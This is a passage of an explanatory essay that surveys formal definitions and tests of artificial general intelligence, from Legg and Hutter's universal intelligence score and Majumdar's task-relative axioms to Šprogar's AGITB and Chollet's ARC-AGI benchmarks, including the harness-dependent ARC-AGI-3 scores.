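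The same method can also give a poor agent a high score. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward once it deviates. If this environment has enough weight, the policy's score comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". The weights also affect how AIXI acts, because it uses them as its initial beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that, with a bad choice of weights, AIXI may not end up acting optimally in every computable environment, as researchers had conjectured it would.

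Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their rigged machines are unnatural choices, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine would still leave the choice of standard open to dispute. The translator can be very short in one direction anyway, since for a margin of 0.001 their rigged machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Their result rules out any guarantee that holds for all reference machines, but it does not show that scores would differ much between the machines people would actually choose.

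In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) cites the result that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal, and blames what he calls "computational dualism". Descartes thought the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland, and Bennett says AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. Success depends on the software, the hardware that runs it and the environment in which it is judged, so in his view a claim about the software alone is pointless.

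This is less damaging to the formula than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter define an agent by its responses, not its code. The agent can even be a human pushing buttons, so a robot can take the test with its body included. But Bennett's objection to measuring an environment's complexity on an arbitrary machine still applies. He proposes comparing whole systems by the tasks they can complete, so that system X is more adaptable than Y if it can complete every task Y can and some others. This comparison needs no weights and therefore no reference machine, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked, including the two specialists in the table.

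### What the score leaves out on purpose

Legg and Hutter's score needs no human judge or human comparison standard, and it measures degrees of intelligence, whereas the imitation game gives only a pass or a fail. But without a comparison standard, the score has no pass mark. It can be used to rank agents by intelligence, but not to determine when an agent becomes an AGI. A person's score could serve as the pass mark if it were known, but Legg and Hutter do not know it. They suspect that it may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

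Legg and Hutter also set no limit on resources. They call limits of the kind Pei Wang includes in his definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited resources are unavoidable, the definition need not mention them, and that if a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

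Legg and Hutter would call Block's lookup table, an enormous table of stored answers, intelligent if it succeeded across a wide range of environments, because they "simply do not care" how it works. Leike and Hutter later proved that such a table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. The table stores what AIXI would do for some number of steps and then repeats a single action forever. Their version of the score gives less and less weight to distant rewards, so if the table stores enough steps, its later actions barely affect its score.

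### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to turn the definition into a test for any system, including apes, children and programs, whatever its speed or ability. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

A real test can use only a small sample of environments and a short time in each, and many computable environments are useless under those conditions. One might give every agent the same reward, or respond only after a million steps. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments that distinguish between agents, react immediately and do not favour high or low scores overall. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure and adapt the sample to the agent's level. They also give complex environments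 more influence than Legg and Hutter do. They define four versions of the test, depending on whether it takes time into account and whether the examiner can interrupt it, and suggest environments that range from simple pattern-finding to mazes and games.

The first comparison with people came in a follow-up, a 2011 paper by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues listed on *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the web page of anYnt, the project behind the test. The paper compared humans with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much reward each action tends to bring, and people did no better than the algorithm. According to Legg and Veness, the environments had only three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and rewards moved along a fixed random path. Insa-Cabrera's team estimated the complexity of each environment by compressing a description of it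 with the program gzip.

A test this small is weak evidence about performance over all computable environments, so the result gives little support to Legg and Hutter's suspicion about human scores. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. Because a basic learning algorithm matches humans on the test, it is also a poor guide to which of them could do a practical task such as drafting a lease. The project's members later proposed a different set of weights, the "Darwin-Wallace distribution", which they describe as more realistic.

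### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They avoided calculating complexity by generating programs at random. If a computer picks each bit at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, it generates a particular 5-bit program with probability 2^−5 and a particular 20-bit program with probability 2^−20. Because this sampling already favours short programs, the tester only has to average the agent's rewards. The weights differ slightly from Legg and Hutter's because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's probability, not just the shortest.

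The reference machine was an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Each random BF program became an environment that read the agent's actions and wrote out rewards and observations. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, since they could not tell whether such a program would ever stop. They also ran every program again with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

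They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. The table lists the agents from lowest to highest score after 100,000 cycles in each environment.

| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | picks any action |
| Freq | usually picks the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | basic Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
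| HLQ(λ) | similar to Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | an approximation of AIXI that builds a model of the environment and plans ahead |

Legg and Veness expected this order. With fewer cycles, the other agents kept their order but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Which agent ranks first therefore depends on the length of the test as well as the weights. Giving MC-AIXI more planning effort consistently raised its score.

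The results barely changed when Legg and Veness altered the number of symbols, the computing limit or the order in which the program wrote out rewards and observations. This is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on a quirk of the reference machine, but every variant was still a form of BF. They acknowledge that they have only one data point, but find it encouraging that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried. Leike and Hutter's theorem, published four years later, does not contradict this finding, because a result about the worst possible machines does not show how a typical one behaves.

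The test covered much less than the definition does. Almost 40% of the usable programs were no more than 10 symbols long. Legg and Veness reported that programs of fewer than 5 symbols made dull environments and that many 30-symbol programs looked incomprehensible to them. None of these environments resembles the work people hope an AGI will do. In theory, the definition's infinite sum includes environments where an agent must draft leases or nurse patients, but a sample of short BF programs will practically never include one.

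Legg and Veness consider using a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each kind of challenge would be as likely in the test as in life. They expect such a machine to be far harder to build. Its designers would also have to decide how common each challenge is, and simplicity weights were attractive because they seemed to avoid that decision. Another option, in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, is to keep the formula but apply it to a smaller set of environments, such as games.

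Even with a manageable set of environments, adding up the scores can be a problem. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) warns that averaging scores from different tasks may be meaningless if they are not on a common scale. For example, getting half the points in a maze may be a very different achievement from getting half the points in a translation. He suggests setting an acceptable level of performance for each task and measuring difficulty by the computing steps needed to find a solution that reaches it, though someone still has to choose that level.

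## What finite tests can show about unlimited inputs

Legg and Hutter's score covers infinitely many environments and Block's definition covers every possible remark, but a tester can only run a finite number of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that a claim to have built AGI is meaningless without a specified range of tasks, and that even with one, no algorithm can certify the claim. He is largely right that the tasks must be specified, but several of his proofs show less than he claims.

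### "Any problem" includes unsolvable ones

One popular definition of an AGI is a system that can solve any problem. Without restrictions, those problems include undecidable ones, which no single program can answer correctly in every case. One of these is the halting problem, which also makes Legg and Hutter's score incomputable. Suppose a system could always tell whether a given program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that gives the system its own code and does the opposite of what the system predicts. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such system can exist, however much data or computing power its makers have.

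If the definition leaves out the impossible problems, its meaning depends on which problems remain. A system that can solve "any problem in school algebra" is very different from one that can solve "any problem a lawyer meets". Majumdar concludes that the universal definition is "either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty".

A restricted range can still be very wide, and stating it is informative, so "empty" is too strong. The impossibility also depends on what counts as solving a problem. Under Block's definition, "I can't tell" could be a sensible reply to a question about whether a program stops. A definition could require an answer wherever an expert could find one and an admission of ignorance everywhere else. That would still be hard to meet, although Majumdar expects any such weakening of "solve" to make the word vacuous.

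### AGI relative to a task distribution

Majumdar's alternative is a formula with blanks to fill in, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). The table lists what each symbol means, using a law firm as an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | the agent | a language model with its harness |
| T | the task family, meaning all the tasks under consideration | drafting leases |
| μ (mu) | the task distribution | how often each kind of lease comes up at the firm |
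| Π (capital pi) | the performance measure, here from 0 to 1 | a senior lawyer's mark |
| B | the budget for computing, memory, practice, time and tools | one hour and a legal database |

An agent has to satisfy nine axioms to count as an AGI relative to these choices. The first, breadth, states that for a task τ (tau) drawn from μ,

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

θ (theta) is the pass mark and δ (delta) is the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the agent must have at least a 95% chance of scoring 0.8 or more on a lease drawn at random from the firm's work, within the hour.

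The other axioms require the agent to adapt during a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills, withstand small changes to a task, pursue high-level goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints. The axiom about tools can exclude a very good agent because it requires tools to raise the average score by some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.05, an agent that averages 0.97 without tools cannot qualify, because the maximum score is 1. The axiom about earlier tasks has the same defect.

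The formula does not require the task family to be wide. If T contained only chess positions, Deep Blue could satisfy the breadth axiom. In his proof that generality is relative, Majumdar compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well to one containing only a task it does badly. He counts the agent as an AGI under the first distribution, although it has shown competence at only one task. The formula is a useful checklist of what a claim has to specify, but it does not set how broad a system's abilities must be for it to count as general.

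Majumdar also infers, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, that no agent can count as an AGI independently of the task distribution. His theorem shows only that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average score across all distributions equals its score on its worst task. An agent therefore does well under every distribution exactly when it does well on every task on the list, which is a demanding but meaningful standard.

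### What 300 passes prove

Suppose a tester draws tasks independently from μ, and the agent fails a fraction ε of them in the long run. The chance that it passes n tasks in a row is (1 − ε)^n. To find the highest failure rate still plausible after n passes, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for ε. For small ε, (1 − ε)^n is close to e^(−nε), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n.

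After 300 passes with no failures, the upper limit on an agent's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have a probability of 0.99^300, about 4.9%, of passing all 300 tasks. The result therefore supports "fails less than 1% of the time" with 95% confidence, which means that agents with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. Supporting a limit of 0.1% in the same way takes 3,000 passes, and supporting one in a million takes 3 million.

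The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If μ contains no tax returns, 300 good leases are no evidence about tax returns. They also don't show that the system would succeed on every input. If all of the 10^80 possible 20-word messages were equally likely, a failure rate just under 1% would mean almost 10^78 failures.

The calculation also assumes independent tasks and a single attempt at the test. 300 variations on ten leases are closer to ten independent tasks than to 300. If a company tries 20 versions of a system that each fail 1% of the time, there is about a 63% chance that at least one version passes all 300 tasks.

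An agent may also score higher on tasks it has practised than on new ones. Majumdar uses a known result that limits the expected gap to √(2I/n), where n is the number of practice tasks and I is the amount of information the trained agent contains about them, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). With 300 tasks and 1.5 nats, the expected gap is at most 0.1. With 150 nats, the limit is 1, which is uninformative if scores range from 0 to 1. Majumdar concludes that gains on practice tasks are unreliable evidence when I is small. The formula implies the opposite, because an agent that has stored little about particular tasks should score about as well on new ones.

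### One failure and many passes

A single failure disproves the claim that an agent passes every task, and no sample can prove that claim. But a claim about the agent's failure rate can still be true after a failure. If the agent fails one of the 300 tasks, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate rises only from 1% with no failures to about 1.6%.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes a system that passes every finite test in a growing series but still responds wrongly to almost all inputs. If the inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the test covers those up to 10, the system responds correctly to exactly those inputs and wrongly to all later ones. When the tester adds input 11, the system's next version handles that too but fails from 12 onwards.

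Such a system has to be built around the test. When the tester fixes the system first and then draws inputs at random, the system will probably fail if the inputs it gets wrong carry a substantial share of the weight. Random sampling protects against this trick only up to the 3/n limit, so it can still miss failures on sufficiently rare inputs.

Majumdar argues that a tester who does not know μ cannot settle the question by sampling, even if some failures are tolerated. He claims that any rule based on n samples is wrong at least half the time in the worst case. His proof compares a distribution on which the agent never fails with one on which it fails more often than the tolerance allows, but these are easy to tell apart. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the agent fails 6% of the time under the second distribution. A tester who gives 100 tasks and rejects the agent after any failure will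 always accept it under the first distribution and will reject it 99.8% of the time under the second.

The difficulty he describes does arise near the boundary, because no sample of ordinary size can distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 5.0001%. In practice, certifiers can allow for this by accepting an agent when the evidence indicates a rate below 1%, rejecting it when the evidence indicates a rate above 5%, and otherwise reporting an unclear result.

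### How far the tasks have to shift

Majumdar's fragility theorem concerns what happens if the tasks change after the test. He measures the change by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any set of tasks' probability before the change and its probability after. If commercial leases rise from 10% to 15% of the firm's work, residential leases fall by the same amount, and nothing else changes, the distance is 5%.

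According to the theorem, an "arbitrarily small" shift can make an agent violate the breadth axiom if there is any task it fails. The proof multiplies the original distribution by 1 − η (eta) and adds the remaining weight, η, to one task that the agent fails. The failure rate is then at least η, so the agent violates the axiom if η is greater than the tolerated rate, δ. But this means the proof works only for shifts larger than δ. If δ is 5%, the shift must be more than 5%, which is not arbitrarily small.

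A smaller shift is enough if the agent already fails occasionally. For an agent that fails 1% of the time under the original distribution, the new failure rate is

0.01 × (1 − η) + η = 0.01 + 0.99η

This exceeds 0.05 when η is greater than about 0.04, so the construction needs a shift of about 4%. No other construction can work with a smaller shift, because the failing tasks have to go from 1% of the weight to more than 5%, and the total variation distance is always at least as large as that increase.

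The calculation therefore also guarantees that this agent will satisfy the breadth axiom after any shift smaller than 4%. In general, the margin is the tolerated failure rate minus the actual one. "Arbitrarily small" is correct only if the definition tolerates no failures or the agent is already exactly at the limit. In practice, 4% is not much protection, because a change in the law could easily turn one lease in ten into a kind the agent gets wrong.

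Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. Under the theorem, an agent violates the robustness axiom if some change, such as rewording, substantially lowers its score on any fraction of the tasks. But that axiom also has a tolerance. If the tolerance is 5% of tasks and rewording lowers the score on only 1%, the agent satisfies the axiom. The last step of the proof is valid only when the tolerance is zero.

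### Rice's theorem

Majumdar's claim that no algorithm can certify AGI rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Gumbau Mezquita contrasts semantic properties with structural ones, such as having a description with at most 100 states, which an algorithm can check by reading the description. A behavioural definition of AGI ignores a program's structure, so Rice's theorem seems to apply to it.

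The proof of Rice's theorem uses the halting problem. Suppose a certifier could tell whether any given program is an AGI, and let G be a program that is one. For any other program P, a programmer can write a new program that first runs P, discards the result and then behaves like G. If P stops, the new program eventually behaves exactly like G, so the certifier accepts it. If P runs forever, the new program never responds to anything, so the certifier rejects it. The certifier could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, which no algorithm can do.

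Majumdar applies this to his formula. Whether an agent satisfies the axioms depends only on its behaviour, and he assumes that some agents satisfy them and others do not. He concludes that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it satisfies the axioms.

### Agents with a time limit

The proof of Rice's theorem fails when there is a time limit, and Majumdar's definition gives every agent a budget. If the new program has an hour to respond, the certifier can run it for an hour and see whether it responds. It doesn't matter whether P would have stopped later.

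Rice's theorem covers all programs, but Majumdar's certifier has to judge only agents that keep within the budget. To connect the two, he shows that each such agent computes some function and treats a run that goes over budget as one that never ends. Applying the theorem also requires the converse, that every computable function has an agent that computes it, however long that takes, and this is false under a fixed budget. The certifier also doesn't have to wait forever for a run that goes over budget, because it can count the steps and stop.

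Suppose the budget allows a fixed number of steps, each task has a finite horizon (a maximum number of exchanges), and the messages use a finite alphabet. The agent can then encounter only finitely many histories, and a certifier can simulate its response to each. If there are also finitely many tasks and the certifier can calculate the scores, it can check the axioms in a finite number of steps.

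In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in a related proof about whether a system will always keep the goal its users set. They construct systems that simulate a program and switch to another goal if the program stops. No algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether it will keep its goal forever. But they note that simulation can check any finite period chosen in advance.

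Certification can also be possible when the list of tasks is endless. Suppose the weights of the tasks are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first five tasks have a combined weight of 31/32, or about 96.9%, so an agent that passes them meets a requirement of 95% whatever it does on the rest. If it fails one of them, the certifier may have to check more tasks, but the checking could go on forever only if the tasks the agent fails have a combined weight of exactly 5%.

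A finite check can still take too long to finish. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. An exhaustive search would find the best move in each, but no computer could complete it. Simulating every history that a language model might encounter is just as impractical. These checks are intractable, whereas Rice's theorem concerns undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in general, even with unlimited time.

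Gumbau Mezquita argues that an exhaustive search can in principle check a safety property of a single finite system, but that no algorithm can decide whether such a property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations. This limit matters to someone who wants one guarantee to cover everything a self-modifying system might become, but no such guarantee is needed to test whether a particular system meets a definition of AGI today.

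### Every program or one program

Even for programs without a budget, Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. Some programs can still be assessed. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly not an AGI. A certifier might also answer "don't know", or accept only programs written in a form that is easier to check. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of type systems, which restrict how people write programs so that a compiler can guarantee certain properties before a program runs.

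Majumdar also concludes that an AGI cannot certify itself, and that plans for self-improvement that rely on it doing so are "ill-posed". But his proof is about a procedure inside an agent that would judge all agents correctly, not about an agent's verdict on itself. A program that always prints "I am an AGI" is correct if it happens to be one, although its output is worthless as evidence. A self-improving system could instead test its successor on 300 new tasks drawn from a stated distribution. If the successor passed them all, the result would support the same 1% limit as it would for a human tester.

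### Five thousand trials in place of infinity

A test suite has to replace unlimited requirements with a finite set of cases. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes 12 requirements that Šprogar believes any system with human-level general intelligence must meet. Its Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB) has one test for each requirement, and a system must pass all 12. The system receives a stream of ten-bit signals with no stated meaning and has to predict the next one. Among other things, it must learn repeating sequences, recognise a familiar sequence despite an error, and apply a rule to a signal it has never seen.

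One requirement is that every input leaves a permanent trace, so that two copies of a system with different histories remain distinguishable whatever happens afterwards. In the test, one copy receives a signal twice, and the other receives it once, followed by silence. Both then receive the same long series of inputs. To pass, they must then make different predictions at some point in a long random sequence.

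Šprogar acknowledges that no system with a fixed amount of memory can meet this requirement exactly, because it would need a different internal state for every possible history. The finite test therefore replaces this requirement with a different one that some machines can meet. He also says that a non-intelligent system that met all 12 requirements would refute his hypothesis, but no system with fixed memory could provide that refutation if this requirement is taken literally.

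Where a requirement calls for unlimited repetition, AGITB uses 5,000 trials, which its code calls "SimulatedInfinity". A system must succeed in every trial of each test that uses random inputs. By the 3/n rule, passing all 5,000 trials supports a failure rate below 0.06% for inputs generated in the same way. Some of the tests use repeating sequences of seven signals in which no bit is on twice in a row. Each of the ten bits has 29 permitted patterns, so there are 29^10, or about 4 × 10^14, such sequences. If each trial used one of these sequences, chosen uniformly at random, a system with a failure rate just under 0.06% could still fail on about 250 billion of them.

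The three tests without random inputs run only once, and one of them is the test of generalisation. The system learns several sequences in which a pattern moves one place to the right at each step, then sees a new pattern and has to predict the same movement. Success shows that the system can apply this one rule. It is evidence of a general ability to find rules only if we assume that a system able to manage one rule would manage others.

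Šprogar tested that assumption by trying to beat his own tests. He built a learner from a small neural network, statistics about which bits follow which, a switch between the two, and a built-in preference for explaining changes as shifts of the whole pattern. After he tuned it using its earlier failures, it passed all 12 tests, although he says it is not intelligent in any meaningful sense. He concludes that a pass is meaningful only for a system whose developers did not know the tests, and he reports that no such system has passed.

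A failure is more informative, but it rules out AGI only if the requirement is necessary. One of the 12 requirements is that a system start without any knowledge of its environment. Large language models violate the intent of this requirement because they learn from huge amounts of text before anyone uses them. They can still pass the test, which only checks that new copies of a system are identical and so cannot detect knowledge that all the copies share. Enforcing the requirement as intended would exclude these models because of how they acquired their abilities, however well they performed.

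## Chollet's definition by skill learning and the ARC-AGI tests

Šprogar's tuned learner passed all 12 of his tests because he had built it with those tests in mind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, used this problem as the starting point for a definition of intelligence. He argued that skill at a task that developers know in advance is a poor measure of intelligence, because they can raise that skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

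### How developers buy skill

Deep Blue's skill at chess came from what its programmers put into it. Chollet also describes a program that gets its skill from data. It stores past situations with the right action for each, and in a new situation it takes the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but more examples would never make it better at handling novelty, because that ability depends only on how it measures similarity.

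A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

If a person plays chess well, we can reasonably infer some general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess. The inference fails for a machine if its programmers worked out how to play and built that knowledge in. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do one particular task.

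Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He thinks human ability is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He therefore uses "general" to mean covering the range of tasks that people can learn, and he calls AGI in any absolute sense a "conceptually unsound" goal.

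### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The tasks come from a chosen scope, and the value of each task is how much the people measuring the system care about it. The full formula also averages over the courses of training that could bring the system to the required skill. The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's weights do.

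Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. Priors are the share of those bits that the system's starting state supplies, so if it supplies 200, the priors are 0.2. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, divided by the same 1,000 bits. A learner that takes in the missing 800 bits the first time it receives them has an experience of 0.8. A slower learner that needs another 1,000 bits' worth of repetition has an experience of 1.8.

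Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when someone has the starting system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. If 500 of the solution's 1,000 bits are missing, it is 0.5. With value and skill both at 1, the quick learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 on this task and the slow one scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25.

The shortest program that fits the training examples can fail on new ones. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both but mislabels the next case, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. This example is an argument against expecting the simplest rule to generalise best, though Bennett groups Chollet with Legg and Hutter as equating simplicity with generality.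 Chollet's measure and theirs do both depend on Kolmogorov complexity, and so on the choice of reference machine.

A system that starts with the whole solution has priors of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of about 0, so its score for the task is almost zero. Block's lookup table would therefore score close to zero, although Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent if it succeeded widely enough. Chollet's definition is also not purely behavioural, because two systems can give identical responses and get different scores if one started with more knowledge.

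### Which parts anyone can compute

| Part of the measure | Can it be calculated? | What Chollet's own test does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and value | no, people choose them | uses grid puzzles that all count equally |
| Skill | yes, approximately, from trials | counts the puzzles solved |
| Priors | no | lists the knowledge it assumes |
| Experience | no | gives a few examples of each puzzle |
| Generalisation difficulty | no | uses new puzzles that developers have not seen |

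Researchers can't calculate the last three because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. The lengths of short programs give upper limits on it, but the difference between two upper limits may be larger or smaller than the true difference. Chollet hopes for usable approximations and admits that his test does not quantify generalisation difficulty. In practice, the formula guides the design of tests.

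Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. For example, an experienced surgeon who has become slow to learn new skills can still be intelligent in the everyday sense.

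### Wang's adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang's definition, which requires a system to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, also makes learning more important than skill. Bennett describes how Wang applies it in his own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which draws conclusions from incomplete and uncertain evidence and revises what it knows as new inputs arrive. Bennett prefers Wang's definition to Chollet's, partly because it does not treat intelligence as a property of software alone. He also thinks a system that adapts in this way will be able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments anyway.

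Chollet's and Wang's definitions differ on a program that needs only three examples to solve a puzzle but takes a century to work out the answer. Chollet's formula measures information, so the century doesn't lower the program's score. He mentions that other versions of the formula could include computing power, time, energy and risk. Wang defines intelligence as working within such limits, and this program would miss every deadline. However, Wang's definition gives no score, so it can't be used to rank two systems that both adapt.

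### A puzzle in words

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, most of them made by hand, of which 200 are private. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three attempts to draw the second. An answer is correct only if the size of the grid and every cell are right.

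The puzzles require no prior knowledge beyond what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and that agents pursue goals, along with a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry. No puzzle requires language or pictures of real things. Chollet acknowledges that psychologists have not settled exactly what Core Knowledge includes.

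In one puzzle, the solver has to find the object that appears most often. The first example in a simplified version could show two blue crosses and a red square, with a cross nearest the top left corner. The answer is a single blue cross, so the rule might be to copy the blue object, the object nearest the corner or the most common object. The second example has one blue cross and three red squares, with a square nearest the corner. The answer is a red square, which rules out copying the blue object. The third has four green bars and two yellow rings, with a ring nearest the corner. The answer is a green bar, which rules out copying the object nearest the corner.

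The test grid contains two blue crosses, two green bars and three yellow rings. The answer is one yellow ring on a grid just large enough to hold it. If the ring is three cells wide and three high, the answer grid has eight yellow cells around an empty one. Memorising this rule does not help with the next puzzle, which might involve a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles.

### Results on the first two versions

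People find these puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles and together solved all of them. Programs did much worse for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that in 2020 the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, it says, the top score rose to 53.5%, with models that trained further on each puzzle's examples before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts that year's top score at 55.5%, by a team called MindsAI. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, also made rapid progress on the test.

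ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30. A team from Nvidia won that year's competition with a score of 24%, using a small model trained partly on artificial puzzles. Competition entries have to run on limited computing power, so these scores do not show what the largest commercial models could do.

The foundation suspects that such models learned to solve both kinds of puzzle partly through practice. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers that ARC-AGI uses for them, although the prompt had not mentioned the test or explained the numbering. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but it does not show how much the data raised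 its score. Chollet had tried to make puzzles that were hard to mass-produce, but developers had apparently still found a way to improve models' skill at them through large-scale training.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to win by luck, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

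The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private ones. To make practice less useful, the designers made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them. They also checked that the games differed from each other by looking for a single program that could solve two of them. If such a program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the two games were probably too similar.

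The score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the system's number, squared. If the human figure is 10 and the system takes 100 actions, it gets (10/100)^2, or 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth has 5/15. A system that matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores 6/15 + (4/15 × 0.25), or about 47%. A cap on the score for each game stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the others.

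Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that each game met this standard. The human action count for a level is the median among people who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. By that estimate, a system that scores 100% does much better than a typical tester.

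In a preview with early games in July 2025, the best program scored 12.58%. On the full test at its release in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by late July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter. These seem to be the highest published scores as of early October 2026.

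At its highest reasoning setting and with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. However, the score counts only what a system does during a game. In Chollet's terms, it measures part of the system's experience and none of its priors. Outsiders don't know how much Astra had already learned from similar games.

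### Two harnesses and two scores

On the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and the rules are the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which means summarising a long conversation so that the model can continue. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning setting.

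| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. How much it could remember mattered more than how much it reasoned before each move. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because with no effort it did its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness kept.

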